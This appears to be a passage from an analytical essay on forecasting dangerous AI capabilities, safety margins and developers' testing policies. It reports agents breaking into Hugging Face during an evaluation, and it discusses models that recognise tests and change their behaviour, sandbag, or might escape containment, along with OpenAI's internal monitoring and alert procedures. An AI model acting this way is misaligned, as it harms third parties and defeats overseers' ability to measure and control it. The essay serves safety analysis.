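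Forecasting would close that gap if it could predict far enough ahead. It has worked best for abilities that smaller models already had. When smaller models could only guess, the longest successful forecast covered about a fourfold increase in compute. Forecasts also need to be paired with capability limits. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on 30 November, to be measured partly by perplexity.

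Gradual improvement creates a different problem, because it is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

Anthropic has since revised the threshold more than once. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", so it can't easily tell when to act even though it has had plenty of warning.

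### How large a margin has to be

Suppose instead that models improve gradually, but nobody can forecast the score that matters. A developer then has to act while the score is still safe, and the margin has to cover whatever growth can happen before the next test. If a capability doubles every d months and tests are t months apart, it can grow between tests by a factor of

growth = 2^(t / d)

If tests are six months apart, a time horizon that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of about 1.7 between tests, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of about 2.4. AISI estimated both doubling times for its cyber time horizon, the second only three months after the first, so a margin based on the first estimate would have been too small by the time of the second.

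A buffer in compute is harder to use, because a tester sees scores and has to translate. Take a capability that becomes dangerous when a model succeeds half the time, and suppose the alarm should go off at a sixth of the compute needed to get there. In the simple model, the right score for the alarm depends on the exponent, which sets how steeply the score rises:

| Exponent | Success rate at a sixth of the compute | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
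|---|---|---|
| 0.93 (three-digit addition in GPT-3) | 2.5% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 31% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 0.3% |

For a capability as steep as addition, a tester making ten attempts would most likely see no successes when the alarm should go off. Someone who knew the exponent could set the alarm correctly, but they would more or less have a forecast already. A numerical buffer therefore requires much of the knowledge it is meant to replace. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because, it said, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to establish how large the buffer should be.

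Partial credit can reveal progress well below a 2.5% success rate, as long as some of the credit goes to the part of the task that models find hard.

The margin also has to allow for people who get more out of a model than its testers did. Anthropic's 2024 review found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N (sampling several answers and keeping the best), though Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. Still, the two allowances multiply, so if a capability can grow 2.4 times before the next test and a determined user can get twice as much from the model as the tester did, the developer needs a nearly fivefold margin.

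### If the model changes abruptly

If a capability appears abruptly in the model, a safety margin on earlier models won't help, because they have no partial progress to measure. The developer has to test the new model, starting while it is still in training. Even if the developer tests ten evenly spaced checkpoints during a 100-day run, a sudden change will go unnoticed for five days on average and ten at most. The developer therefore has to contain the model before knowing whether containment is necessary.

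Testing models for dangerous capabilities can also cause harm. METR reported that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

A few weeks later, OpenAI discovered a model's capability level between releases. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that test results from "the past few days" on Astra, a model still in development, were so strong that OpenAI could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities. All three readings are compatible with this announcement, since a smooth curve can also cross a threshold between two rounds of tests.

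OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release and holding back its largest planned run while it studied smaller ones. Studying smaller runs first is a sensible precaution if capabilities improve gradually, but if they appear abruptly, a small run may give no indication of what the large model will be able to do.

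OpenAI's other measures depend less on which reading is right. The company now isolates risky workloads from the internet and runs detectors on the model's internal activity at every token it generates. Automated investigators follow up anything suspicious, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the monitored activity.

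Building containment in advance is expensive if most capabilities turn out to arrive gradually. It may still fail if they arrive suddenly, because engineers have to build it without knowing how good the next model will be at escaping.

### What developers' policies require

Developers usually test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, during training and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The details have changed a good deal, and Anthropic's policy has moved steadily away from fixed numbers:

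| | 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 (current) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tests every three months | Tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models |
| Margin | Sixfold buffer | A case that the model is sufficiently far from the threshold, with informal estimates of further progress | No fixed margin |
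| Elicitation | 1% of compute | Match the effort expected of adversaries | No fixed rule |

(Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing. Three times the compute with algorithms three times as efficient makes nine times the effective compute.)

Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests in 2024 because the three-month schedule had led its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. The longer interval is reasonable if capabilities grow slowly, but less so if they can appear within a few months.

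The current schedule covers reports, not tests. A Risk Report may be up to 30 days out of date when it is published, and the next may come six months later, so the latest report can be about seven months out of date. Anthropic partly fills this gap with extra analyses. It publishes one when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, and one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

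Both triggers depend on Anthropic judging that the new model is more capable or more dangerous, which it can do only after some testing. A model that had gained one harmful skill but was otherwise ordinary might not set off either trigger.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its rules on levels of capability in three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open unprecedented new ones. Models at the High level need safeguards before release. Models at the Critical level need them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

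The rule for the Critical level works only if the developer recognises a Critical model before finishing it. OpenAI recognised Astra as one during development, but introduced much of the monitoring and isolation afterwards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, also points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves.

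In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach and added a second document to cover its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and to revise them if post-training changes what a model can do.

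Since the summer, OpenAI has put more weight on the training process. In September it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says such arguments can't yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because of "emergent complexity at each new level" of capability.

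Outside assessors can now look at models in training too. In November OpenAI signed agreements giving four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to training checkpoints where their work requires it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but notes that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

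### Capabilities that nobody has thought to test

On all three readings, every forecast starts from a score on some task, so no forecast covers a capability nobody has thought to test. Such a capability could surprise everyone even if it grew as smoothly as the loss.

Ganguli and colleagues treated undiscovered capabilities as a problem separate from abrupt scaling. Because a language model accepts any text as input, whole areas of competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to write the right prompt. Their example is AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had finetuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. With suitable inputs, players could get it to discuss any topic they liked, so the makers had in effect given the public general access to GPT-3.

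"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" reports an experiment in predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task it says language models should never be used for. The experiment gave models the same short descriptions of defendants in Florida that earlier researchers had given to people. Nobody had trained the models for this task, and a developer with an ordinary list of benchmarks would have had no reason to test for it.

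Testers can add to the list of capabilities they measure by imagining what a more capable model might do. Steinhardt (2022), in *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, proposes thought experiments for this and argues that taking them seriously often reveals future risks. A thought experiment doesn't show when a capability will appear or how likely it is, but it can help testers decide what to measure, and they can then check whether the measurements follow a trend.

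### What a model can do and what it is inclined to do

The metric-artifact critique is about what models can do, so it has no bearing on what they are inclined to do. Suppose two models are equally good at breaking into computer networks, but one does it only when instructed, while the other also does it to get around obstacles. Both would get the same score on a hacking test, so even a perfect forecast of those scores would not reveal the difference.

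Anthropic treats ability and propensity separately in its policy. A developer can argue that a model won't commit sabotage by showing either that it lacks the ability or that it lacks the propensity. While the risk is only just plausible, the argument may rest mostly on lack of ability, and research on scaling curves can help here. As models improve, the case for lack of ability gets weaker, and the developer has to rely more on evidence about how the model tends to behave.

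A model's inclinations can also distort measurements of its ability. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. OpenAI lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, among the risks for which it is still developing tests. If one model held back on a test and its successor did not, the score would jump without any change in ability, even on a continuous metric.
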